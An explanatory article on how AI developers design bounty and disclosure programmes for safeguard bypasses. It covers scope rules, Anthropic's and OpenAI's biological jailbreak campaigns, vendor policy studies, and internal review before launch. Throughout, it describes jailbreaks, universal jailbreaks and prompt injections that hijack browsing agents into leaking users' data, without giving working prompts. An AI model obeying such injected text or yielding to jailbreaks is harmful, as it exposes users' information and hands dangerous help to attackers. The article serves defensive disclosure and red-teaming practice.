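# Designing bug bounties and disclosure programmes for AI safeguards

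## What is a safeguard disclosure programme, and how does it differ from a software bug bounty?

A safeguard disclosure programme is a channel for people outside an AI company to report ways of getting past the protections on its models. Some programmes pay for valid reports, and a programme may stay open all year or run for a few weeks. AI developers took the idea from software security, where firms have invited outsiders to report faults for decades. Much of the software procedure works unchanged for AI safeguards, but the rest suits them poorly, and several large developers still exclude safeguard reports from their reward programmes.

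### Safeguards and bypasses

A *safeguard* is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers usually combine several. Refusal training trains the model to decline certain requests. A *safety classifier* is a separate AI system that checks the user's prompts and the model's answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Access controls limit who can use a capability. A *safeguard bypass* is any method that makes one of these measures fail, and a *jailbreak* is a bypass achieved through prompting.

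A publisher of detective novels might run a chatbot for its readers, train it not to name the murderer, and use a classifier to block any answer that does. One reader finds wording that gets the name past both safeguards, which is a jailbreak. Another borrows an employee's login, on which no classifier runs. That is also a bypass, but not a jailbreak. The first reader's wording is a minor problem if it works for only one novel, but if it works for every novel in the catalogue, it is a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that succeeds across a wide range of forbidden requests.

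Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in its 2024 announcement *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* that it would call a jailbreak universal if it gets the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. Universality is therefore a matter of degree, and whoever writes the list of questions determines how broadly a jailbreak must work to qualify.

### From report to fix in ordinary software

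The *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* is a short guide from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber security, for organisations that have never taken reports from outsiders. The first component is a contact route, preferably a secure web form, which the organisation advertises in a small text file at a standard place on its website. The second is a policy that tells people who find a vulnerability how to make contact, what to put in the report, what to expect afterwards and which kinds of testing are in or out of scope. A report must name the affected product, describe the weakness and give the steps to reproduce it, but the finder may stay anonymous. The form should give each report a unique reference number so that both sides can follow it.

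Someone at the organisation then validates the report by following the finder's steps. If they cannot reproduce the weakness, they ask the finder for more detail. If the weakness is real, they triage it, which at this stage means rating its severity by a consistent method, and pass it to whoever can repair it. A report closes if it is spam, out of scope or not a vulnerability; if it duplicates an earlier report; if it is informative but needs no repair; or when the organisation has fixed the fault. After a fix, the finder may test again to confirm that it works. The sample policy in the toolkit commits the organisation to a first reply within five working days and sets a target of ten for triage.

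NCSC gives two reasons for having a process for receiving vulnerability reports: adversaries may find the same vulnerability, and a finder with nowhere to report it may publish it. Coordinated disclosure developed in response to the second risk. The finder reports the vulnerability privately first and publishes it after a fix or an agreed period.

None of this requires money, and in the toolkit's sample policy the organisation expressly declines to pay. A bug bounty follows the same steps but adds a reward for valid reports, usually a larger one for a more severe fault. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) cites earlier research which found that bounties bring in more reports, often at a lower cost than a company's own security work. Payment also raises the stakes of every decision in the process, since a finder whose report the organisation closes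 as a duplicate loses a fee as well as some credit.

Bug bounties and other disclosure channels are fairly common among AI companies, but most of their policies don't mention AI-related faults. Piao and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh, reviewed the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 40% ran a bounty, 16% ran an unpaid programme and 36% had no public channel. The remaining 21 companies offered little more than a contact address. Only 48 of the 264 mentioned AI-related faults in their policies.

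### What changes when the fault lies in a safeguard

Piao and colleagues describe an outcome-oriented view, in which an attack counts as a vulnerability if it violates a security property, whatever its mechanism. This seems right for stolen data, since a command that extracts private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. The view seems to fit jailbreaks less well, because a jailbreak typically steals nothing. The model answers a question, as it normally does, and the complaint is that it should not have answered that particular question.

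A report that a safeguard failed has to be judged against a standard, and that standard is much vaguer than in software. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) quotes the definition used by the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities: a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. No developer has an equally exact account of which answers its model should withhold, and a chemistry student and a poisoner may start with the same questions. The paper proposes a broader term, *flaw*, for unexpected behaviour outside a model's defined intent and scope, but grants that intent is hard to quantify and test. It gives the example of Facebook's moderation rules, which are so intricate that an outsider can file a damning report that reveals no flaw, and the company can dismiss a sound report on statistical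 grounds that nobody outside can check. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) broadens the term further to cover conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an "explicit or implicit policy", so a flaw may breach a policy that nobody has written down.

The published policies support this. Piao and colleagues counted 32 mentions of faults that vendors define by a security goal, such as one customer reading another's data, and vendors accepted 29 of them. Eleven vendors mentioned jailbreaks, and three accepted them. Eleven is a small sample, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and it fits the vendors' reasons for rejecting AI-related faults. Seven considered some of the reported behaviour expected of the model, and eight wanted a more demonstrable impact. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is a reasonable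 argument for a software bounty, because no other customer's account is affected, but the harm that safeguards exist to prevent comes later and falls on people who may never have used the product.

A model may not repeat an answer, even one that everyone agrees was out of bounds. A software exploit usually does the same thing each time it is run against the same version of a program, but language models choose their words partly at random, so an identical prompt may fail, succeed and fail again. Cattell and colleagues observe that such models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, and conclude that a report has to meet a statistical threshold. For example, users expect a spam filter to make some errors, so one bad email getting through is not worth reporting, but an easy way to get any email through is. Cattell and colleagues also allow that some failures are so grave that a single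 instance is too many. This randomness makes the NCSC's validation step, in which someone follows the finder's instructions to check the result, unreliable. If a bypass works on one attempt in five, an assessor who tries it three times has about an even chance of seeing nothing and closing a valid report. Five vendors in the Edinburgh study gave poor reproducibility as a reason for exclusion. Hosted models are harder still to check because, as Cattell and colleagues note, users often cannot tell which version they are using, and nobody outside the vendor can reproduce the original fault after a repair.

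Flaws in AI safeguards are also harder to repair than software bugs. A programmer who finds a missing check in the code can close the hole by adding it. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that patches for machine-learning systems often close the hole only in part, and at significant expense or with some loss of performance. The paper predates the current generation of models. Its claim that attacks on such systems were too brittle to matter much outside the laboratory has not held up well, but its point about patches has fared better. Piao and colleagues report that Google told researchers that full mitigation of jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", and that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, described some model issues as ones that "cannot be fixed directly".

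Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) do not accept this as an excuse. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they argue that companies can usually implement a fix once they know of a jailbreak, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, so they know the subject and also have a stake in it. The two positions are partly compatible. A developer can often block a particular technique and its close variants, which is reason enough to want the report, but it cannot show that no rewording will get through. A retest by the finder can therefore show only a lower success rate, and someone has to decide whether it is low enough.

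Finally, a bypass found on one company's model may work on another's. Longpre and colleagues call such faults universal flaws, which are different from universal jailbreaks, a term for bypasses that work across many requests but may affect only one model. Software has shared faults too, since many products contain the same library, but it also has institutions for dealing with them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that since 1988 a coordination centre called CERT/CC has taken in reports, coordinated fixes among the affected vendors and arranged for publication to be delayed. A common naming scheme for products lets an organisation look up whether it runs the faulty one. With a bypass there is often no shared component to look up, and the surest way for a developer to learn whether its model is susceptible is to try the bypass, which it can do only after hearing about it. Longpre and colleagues,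 who compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to write to every affected company separately. Their remedy is a new tool that turns one submission into a standard report and can send it to several developers and coordinating bodies at once, though it depends on developers choosing to take part.

### How the idea reached AI developers

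Proposals to pay for reports of AI flaws predate the current chatbots. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the question whether AI vendors should offer bounties for AI-specific exploits, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers pilot "bias and safety bounties". The earliest AI-related change that Piao and colleagues found in any vendor's policy dates from December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. OpenAI opened a bounty in April 2023 with rewards from $200 to $20,000, but excluded model safety issues because they "do not fit well within a bug bounty program", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023). On 8 August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks against a safeguard system it had not yet released,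 and gave invited researchers early access through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounties. By Anthropic's own account, this expanded an invite-only bounty for model safety issues that it was already running, so Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* was not quite right to report that no technology company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. The scheme was new in targeting flaws that were repeatable and drew out many kinds of bad answer. Anthropic's head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, told Axios that earlier bounties had often excluded jailbreaks altogether. OpenAI has since begun to cover some safety issues, through private campaigns on particular harms and a standing safety bounty that excludes jailbreaks.

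### The British guidance of September 2025

By then two government bodies had begun to examine how far the software model could apply to AI safeguards. On 2 September 2025 the NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British body that evaluates advanced models and their safeguards, published a joint post, AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*. Kate S, the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research, and Robert Kirk, a research scientist at AISI, wrote it. The post distinguishes a Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programme, which pays, on the ordinary meaning of "bounty", from a Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programme, the counterpart to an ordinary disclosure channel. The term "safeguard disclosure programme" covers both. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the agencies started from the NCSC's toolkit and drew on the NCSC's research, AISI's safeguard evaluations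 and AISI's part in judging the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a contest in attacking AI agents. Their suggestions are therefore lessons from practice, and nobody has yet compared programmes that follow them with programmes that do not.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists three principles, one of which is that a programme should have a clearly defined scope so that participants understand what success looks like. In the toolkit, scope mainly covers what finders may do while looking. In a safeguard programme, it must also describe what they are looking for, because no existing specification does.

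The developer should also review its safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses it finds before launching the programme. By contrast, the NCSC wrote its toolkit for organisations with no process at all and encourages them to open a channel. Rowe reports a stronger condition, that developers must already have mature security management and disclosure processes, because without them they might mishandle reported bypasses.

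Reports should have unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing, so that they are easy to track and reproduce. The identifiers come from software bug bounties. The copying tools are a sensible addition because an attack's success can depend on the exact wording of a prompt.

The agencies broadly welcomed such programmes. They expected them to help keep safeguards fit for purpose after deployment, encourage responsible disclosure and give researchers practice. They also warned, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that triaging and managing reports could create significant overheads, and that a programme does not by itself make a model safer.

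The agencies left six questions for further research. They asked what AI developers could borrow from other parts of cyber security, what incentives participants need, and how to mitigate the weaknesses people find, which is difficult when no fix is complete. They also asked whether companies could work together on attacks that transfer between models, how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be deployed, and how public a programme should be. Anthropic has since taken two approaches to the last question. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics is open only to accepted applicants under a confidentiality agreement, while anyone may report to its channel for cyber jailbreaks.

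## What should count as a reportable finding?

A company writing a scope statement makes five decisions: which product and model version finders may test, which harms count, how many different requests a bypass must work on, how detailed the harmful answer must be, and which tests are forbidden. If the company leaves one of these open, it will have to make that decision after a report arrives, when the finder has already done the work without knowing the terms.

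### What vendors' policies accept

Few AI vendors have made these decisions in public. The best evidence is a study by Piao and colleagues, who drew a sample of 264 companies from lists of AI products in nine categories published by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's policy in the contact files that websites publish for security researchers, on three bounty platforms and through search engines, and then checked the company's own site. They found documents for 168 companies. A few of the others may have had a channel that the search missed, but an ordinary finder would probably have missed it too.

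The researchers then searched the documents for AI terms and found 48 companies, 18% of the sample, that mention AI-related faults. They divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted these by theme. As a check, two of them independently sorted the same 100 passages and agreed far more often than chance would produce (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also extracted 140 mentions of particular AI faults from the passages and recorded whether the vendor accepted or excluded each one.

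Vendors accepted nearly everything that resembled an older kind of security fault. All nine mentions of improper access to data were in scope, as were all eight of faulty authorisation and nine of the ten of model extraction (copying a model by querying it). Prompt injection, in which text from a third party takes control of what a model does, was in scope in ten of 14 mentions. Harmful output was in scope in ten mentions and out of scope in 12. Hallucinations were in scope in only one of seven, a smaller share than for jailbreaks. A finder can predict fairly well whether a vendor will accept a fault by asking whether it would have counted before chatbots existed.

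Piao and colleagues also sorted the companies by attitude: 46 clarify how to report AI faults, 115 are silent, and 103 are "restrictive". The last label is harsh, since 96 of the 103 have no reporting channel and only seven explicitly refuse AI reports. A company with a silent policy may still fix AI faults. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, doesn't mention them in its policy but has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Companies also seem to find scope the hardest part to get right. In archived copies of the policies, Piao and colleagues found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and 2025, and more than 57% of them altered the scope.

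Vendors should not necessarily accept reports of everything harmful. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 320 publicly reported incidents. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident data come largely from the press, so they favour newsworthy problems. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors track these problems through separate reporting channels and usage monitoring, but do not call for them to be in scope. This seems right, because a bounty works when someone can report a specific fault rather than a general tendency, such as saying false things.

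The study covers policies only up to August 2025 and had no access to private programmes, where Anthropic and OpenAI do their paid work on jailbreaks. In July 2025, a comparison of seven developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies' safety practices, listed only Anthropic as paying for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI has since started paying for them too. A year after the comparison, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, these two were still the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting a jailbreak, so their rules are the ones worth comparing in detail.

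### Which product, which version and which harm

A model's name does not fully identify what a finder tested, because a company can put different classifiers in front of the same model in different products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a campaign on biological risk that took applications from 23 April to 22 June, therefore covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, the desktop app for OpenAI's coding agent. A bypass that worked on GPT-5.5 anywhere else earned no reward. A target this narrow means that the finder and the assessor are discussing the same system. But an attacker will use whichever product is weakest, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to campaigns that open for a month or two and target one product.

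The scope of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), whose current rules date from 16 March, changes with the company's releases. The programme covers deployed systems with ASL-3 protections, Anthropic's term for a tier of safeguards for its more dangerous models. Accepted participants get free access to a model alias, a name that always points to a copy of the company's most advanced live model and its current classifiers. This means Anthropic need not rewrite its rules at each release. But the target can change before an assessor tries to reproduce a finding, so a report has to record when the test took place.

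OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Its early campaigns each covered a single product. The first covered ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2025) covered only GPT-5. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 campaign into an ongoing private programme, the OpenAI Bio Bounty Program. It doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 and made GPT-5.6 the only model in scope after 27 July. OpenAI promised to tell participating researchers about later changes in scope, so people outside the programme cannot be certain which model is in scope today.

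| Campaign | In scope | What a finder must do | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | ChatGPT agent only | Answer ten biological and chemical questions with one prompt | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | GPT-5 only | The same, without setting off moderation | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Answer five biological questions with one prompt, without setting off moderation | $25,000, later $50,000 |
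| OpenAI, July 2026 onwards | GPT-5.6 | Defeat a "predefined biosafety challenge" with a universal jailbreak | $50,000 |

Both companies have narrowed the harms their bounties cover while raising the rewards. In 2024 Anthropic offered $15,000 for jailbreaks in a range of high-risk domains. The following year, its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced up to $25,000 for jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Anthropic's current rules offer up to $35,000 and cover only biological threats. OpenAI's question set likewise began with biology and chemistry and now mentions only biology. Neither company's rules give a reason. The companies may fear the most harm from biology, and it is easier to find reviewers who can judge answers in a single subject.

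The public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened on 25 March covers quite different harms. Most of them arise when an AI agent acts, rather than when a model answers. The programme accepts:

- attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, provided that this works at least 50% of the time;
- cases where one of OpenAI's agents performs a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale;
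- other harmful actions by an agent, if the report shows "plausible and material harm";
- leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about a model's reasoning;
- ways round account bans, trust checks and controls on automated use.

Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI directs people interested in them to its private campaigns. The announcement gives no maximum reward. A flaw outside the list may still earn a reward, case by case, if it creates a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition addresses the old complaint that jailbreaks cannot be patched, because it requires a fault that someone can repair. Finders can learn what a case-by-case clause means only from past decisions. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises OpenAI for not publishing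 these, which leaves outsiders unable to tell what the company has accepted or refused, or why.

### How broad and how detailed

Anthropic asks for a universal *technique*, while OpenAI asks for one *prompt*. If a method has to be adapted to each question, Anthropic could still treat it as a single technique and pay for it in full, but under OpenAI's April rules it could earn only a discretionary award for a "partial win". OpenAI handled this case better in its earlier GPT-5 campaign, where it set aside $10,000 for the first team to answer all ten questions with several prompts.

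A general bypass technique is a much more serious failure of the safeguard than a bypass that works on one question, because an attacker can rely on it for help through all the stages of a project. A single-question bypass gives the attacker one answer, and the developer can often block it individually. General techniques are also rarer, so requiring breadth keeps down the number of reports to review.

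Requiring breadth can exclude important findings, because a narrow bypass can matter a great deal if the harm is grave. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks, which they say led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, days after its launch. If their account is right, a finding that would have failed any test of universality had larger consequences than most that would pass. After this episode, Anthropic opened an unpaid public channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks. It is therefore sensible to require breadth for a large reward, but not for accepting a report.

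OpenAI's rule for attacks on agents is based on how reliably an attack works, while the jailbreak programmes use breadth. An attack that hijacks an agent in at least half of attempts is in scope even if it makes the agent do only one harmful thing. This is appropriate because a single leak of someone's private messages is harmful enough. The 50% threshold is a convention, though, and a handful of attempts can't show whether an attack meets it. An attack that worked one time in five would fall below the threshold, but someone who used it on 10,000 agents would still hijack about 2,000 of them.

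How much detail to require is the hardest of the five decisions to put into words. Anthropic wants answers that contain "highly specific harmful information", and pays on a sliding scale according to an internal rubric that measures how detailed and accurate they are. The company decides what counts as substantial at its "sole criteria and discretion". Accuracy belongs in the rubric because a model whose safeguards have been bypassed may still confidently give a useless protocol. A finder without training in biology can't tell whether a protocol is accurate, and so can't know what the work is worth before submitting it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish rubrics in enough detail that a domain expert could judge whether a submission qualifies. That is reasonable for the marking criteria, but a rubric that included the correct answers would itself be dangerous.

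Several companies judge whether an answer is detailed enough to report by comparing it with what is already public. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only make a model rude or return information that is easy to find with a search engine. Google (2023) excluded using an AI product to do something harmful that other tools already make possible, such as getting an answer to a harmful question when that answer is already online. This comparison is sound in principle but needs care in practice, because a model may combine scattered public facts into something usable even though each fact on its own would be excluded.

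### What a fixed question set can check

The example of the detective novel publisher shows why both companies rely on a list of questions. Suppose the publisher offers to pay for universal jailbreaks of its chatbot. It chooses ten novels, records the murderer's name in each and gives finders the titles. A submission succeeds if one prompt gets all ten names. The assessor doesn't have to decide what counts as universal, and a second assessor would give the same mark. Finders know when they have finished. After a repair, the publisher can run the prompt on the same ten titles and count how many names the chatbot still reveals.

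A biological question set works the same way, except that marking takes expertise and the questions are themselves sensitive. Anthropic shows them only to accepted participants. This is understandable, since a list of the questions a company fears most would help someone who wanted to misuse it. But it also means that nobody outside the programme can establish whether a technique qualifies.

OpenAI adds two conditions that make the result easier to interpret. The prompt must work from a clean chat, so that an assessor can see the effect without reconstructing a long conversation. It must also work without triggering moderation, which is fair because monitoring is a safeguard too, and an attacker who is detected may soon lose the account. Anthropic likewise lists testing whether its monitoring can detect attacks among its programme's aims. But a method that needs twenty messages fails OpenAI's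 conditions as written, however well it works, and a method that triggers an alert only after the model has given the answer may fail too.

Five questions are a small sample. If a technique succeeds on 80% of the harmful requests a developer cares about, and the questions are drawn at random from those requests, it has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of clearing five questions and an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of clearing ten. Other things being equal, OpenAI's move from ten questions to five therefore tripled the chance that a technique this far from universal would win the prize. Real question sets are not random draws, and finders can rework a prompt until it passes every question. A prompt fitted to five known questions may do worse on a sixth. A developer could guard against this by holding back a few questions and trying each winning prompt on them. The two companies' published rules do not mention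 this step.

Developers can also overfit to the question set. Training a classifier to block those exact questions will make the programme's results look better without making the model much safer. The list also misses any harm its author left out. If a company receives no successful submissions in a year, it learns that its accepted finders did not beat those questions under those conditions. That is useful, but it is little evidence of how well the safeguards work against misuse in chemistry or cyberattacks.

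### Which tests are forbidden

Prohibitions protect other people while the finder is testing. OpenAI requires anyone testing risks that involve MCP, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data, to follow third parties' terms of service. OpenAI cannot authorise an attack on another company's server. Anthropic allows participants to use its free model alias only for authorised red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards), not for ordinary work.

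In the Edinburgh study, 60% of the policies that mentioned AI listed forbidden actions. Piao and colleagues quote one policy that bans "any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems", which a cautious finder might well read as a ban on jailbreaking. The ambiguity is worse for safeguards than for software because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave note, asking a model for harmful output already breaks developers' usage policies. A safeguard programme's scope statement therefore has to name the usage-policy violations it permits as well as the tests it forbids.

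### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google left jailbreaks out when it extended its rewards to generative AI in 2023, and explained why a year later in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. It argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may never be fully fixable. Because Google pays the first person to report a fault, it would also need rules for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same, which it found hard to write. It also thought that a model might have infinitely many jailbreaks. Google acknowledged that jailbreaks do real harm, said that researchers kept asking for them to be included, and planned grants for selected researchers to work out how to classify and deduplicate them.

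Google kept the exclusion when it announced a dedicated AI reward programme in October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, *How we’re securing the AI frontier*). SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are all out of scope, and quotes Google as saying that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google asks people to report such issues through the feedback tools inside its products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

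The programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI partly answer Google's objections. With a fixed question set, nobody has to trace an effect on another user, because the developer has decided in advance which answers are dangerous. OpenAI's early campaigns also avoided most disputes over duplicates by paying the full prize only for the *first* universal jailbreak. That rule works for a campaign with one winner, but an ongoing programme still has to decide what counts as a duplicate. Anthropic pays for each "novel" universal jailbreak but does not say publicly what makes one novel. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* rule out payment for known issues, which raises the same problem because someone must decide whether new wording is a new issue.

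Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's claim that fixing content problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They point out that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. A single report can therefore be worth more than the removal of a single prompt, which is enough to justify accepting reports even if new classes keep appearing. The endless supply of possible jailbreaks is a good reason to limit what a company pays for, but a much weaker reason to provide nowhere to report a serious one.

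Google excludes model issues from its bounty, and its feedback tools are not an adequate substitute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which gave no acknowledgement and had no place to describe a method rather than a particular answer. A form for legal complaints carried a warning that Google might take no action. SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, also excludes model issues from its bounty but gives an email address for them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A company may reasonably refuse to pay for jailbreaks, but it then needs another channel where people can describe the method to someone who will read the report.

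### Three invented reports

Three hypothetical findings show how the rules work. In the first, a user gets a chatbot to insult him in crude language. In the second, text on a web page makes a browsing agent send the user's address book to a stranger in 13 of 20 attempts. In the third, a single prompt gets the newest models of both companies to give detailed answers to a wide range of dangerous biological questions.

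| Report | Anthropic's Model Safety programme | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Rude answer | Out | Out |
| Hijacked browsing agent | Out; belongs in another channel | In |
| Broad biological bypass | In, for accepted participants who answer the question set; up to $35,000 | Out; belongs in the private biological programme, up to $50,000 |

The rude answer is clearly not a reportable finding. OpenAI gives rude language as an example of what it doesn't want reported, and the insult answers none of Anthropic's biological questions. A way to make the chatbot insult everyone on every subject would not count either, because how broadly a method works doesn't matter if the programme doesn't cover the harm.

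The hijacked agent meets OpenAI's rule because the text comes from a third party, the agent leaks sensitive information and the attack succeeds 65% of the time. Eight successes in 20 would have fallen below the threshold, though the finder might have argued for more trials. Anthropic's Model Safety programme covers only jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its models, so the report has to go elsewhere. The rules send technical faults to the company's general disclosure policy, but their examples are faults in websites and information systems, and a hijacked agent is not obviously one of those. Piao and colleagues quote Anthropic as actively seeking "any reports on model safety concerns", which suggests that the company would accept the report. Finders should not have to infer this, and one more line in the rules could tell them where to send it.

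The biological bypass is the finding both companies most want to hear about, and the hardest to match to a programme. At OpenAI, the finder might try the public bounty's case-by-case clause, but that would probably fail because the rules exclude jailbreaks by name, the victims would be strangers rather than users, and the repair is unlikely to be a discrete step. The finding belongs in the private programme, for which the finder must apply with a name, an affiliation and relevant experience, and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic also requires an application and an agreement. The finder would see the questions only after completing these steps, and could then learn whether the prompt gets the model to answer them. If it fails on one question, the finding would be a partial win at OpenAI, while its value at Anthropic would depend on the rubric.

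If the same prompt worked for chemical weapons but not biological ones, it would have fitted Anthropic's 2025 rules and could have earned at least a partial award in OpenAI's first two campaigns. Under the current rules, it appears to fit neither company's paid programme. Its finder would have to wait for one of the targeted rounds that Anthropic occasionally runs to test new classifiers, and that round might not cover chemistry.

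## What should be fixed before a programme opens?

A developer should deal with the weaknesses it already knows about before it invites outsiders to look for more, which is one of the NCSC and AISI's principles for safeguard disclosure programmes. Dealing with a weakness doesn't always mean repairing it. AISI found some form of bypass in every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025), so a developer that waited until no bypass could be found would never open a programme. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Safeguards Report* (2025) likewise predicts that new vulnerabilities will emerge. A developer can still look for the weaknesses outsiders would find in the first week, repair those it can, and decide what to do about the rest.

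### Why known weaknesses come first

Outsiders start with techniques that are already public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that anyone can look up. If the developer of either model had opened a bounty then, many of the first reports would probably have described bypasses that its own staff could have found. Someone would still have had to read, reproduce and answer each report, and the developer would have had to either pay the finder or turn them away.

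A developer that can't keep up with the weaknesses it knows about will also handle new reports badly. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company where some of them work, maintains a safety classifier for its customers' language models. When Sangfor's staff did all the work by hand, they could handle three or four new kinds of threat a month. In two months of 2026, 15 arrived without any bounty to attract them. At the old rate, the team would have dealt with only six to eight. A company in that position would gain little from a bounty that brought in more reports.

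### The foundations

The NCSC toolkit sets out four foundations that a safeguard programme also needs: a contact route, a policy, a named owner for each product and a working repair process. To keep the contact route current, the toolkit recommends giving a website's contact file an expiry date less than a year ahead. An AI developer must also decide which inbox takes safeguard reports. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, advises programmes to decide this before the volume of AI reports forces them to. For example, the rules of Anthropic's security bounty, which covers faults in its code and infrastructure, exclude jailbreaks but give a separate email address for them.

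Deciding who should handle a report is harder for safeguards than for a website, because several teams may each own part of one model's safeguards. The NCSC tells organisations to pass each report to the person responsible for the affected product, or to raise it with the supplier if a third party runs it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a dozen detailed reports that AISI made while testing the company's biological safeguards. Some led to engineering changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further classifier training. If OpenAI had sent every report to the classifier team, some would have gone to people who couldn't fix the problem.

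The toolkit includes response plans for the two weaknesses that finders most often report to the NCSC's own service. Each plan explains the weakness and recommends a fix, so a team doesn't have to work one out when it receives its first report. A developer could write similar plans for the most common bypasses it finds in its own review. The toolkit also says that an organisation need not commit to a timescale for repairs. That is reasonable for a small charity with a website, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that AI developers set their own timelines and don't guarantee to act on a finding. A developer that has timed its own repairs can at least tell finders roughly how long a fix is likely to take.

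### An internal review, step by step

The review begins by collecting every claimed bypass. Sangfor's staff gather new techniques from customer feedback, internal attack exercises, recent research papers and security forums. They document each one with a description and at least 30 examples. A developer should also search its unanswered mail, since a report that received only an automated reply may still describe a working bypass.

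Sangfor also looks for harms that nobody has described yet. Its software measures how different each live conversation is from the classifier's training data and groups the most unusual ones. When a group reaches 30 conversations, staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm, an innocent change in what customers ask about, or noise.

Next, the reviewers run the collected cases against the current safeguard, in the product that the programme will cover, because some old cases may no longer work or may never have worked. They also need a strict definition of success. *PatchBench* (2026), a collection of confirmed model failures for testing repairs, includes only cases in which the model gave harmful help that someone could act on. It leaves out vague answers because they make it hard to tell whether a repair has removed the behaviour.

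Reviewers should record how many attempts they made as well as how many succeeded. If a bypass fails 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. After 100 straight failures, that limit falls to about 3%. If reviewers write only "could not reproduce", readers can't tell these two results apart. Each bypass that works then gets an owner and a date for a decision.

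Finally, the developer keeps the cases as a *regression set*, tests that it reruns after every change to the safeguard. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a system for protecting AI agents, has a sensible procedure. Before anyone designs a repair, the team divides the examples into a pool for developing the change and separate pools for testing it. All variants from one attack campaign stay in the same pool. Otherwise the engineers could train on one version of a prompt, test on a near copy, and overestimate how much they had fixed. Whoever proposes a change cannot alter the labels on the examples or approve the change.

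The set must also contain harmless requests, because a classifier that blocks everything would pass a test made only of attacks. Sangfor uses the F1 score, which falls when a classifier misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. A new version goes live only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. Sangfor measures that loss against the previous version, so a classifier could in principle lose five points in every round without ever failing the test. This did not happen over Sangfor's six rounds, where the score on the first new threat went from 96.65 after its own round to 96.24 at the end. A developer could remove the risk by also comparing each version with the best earlier score.

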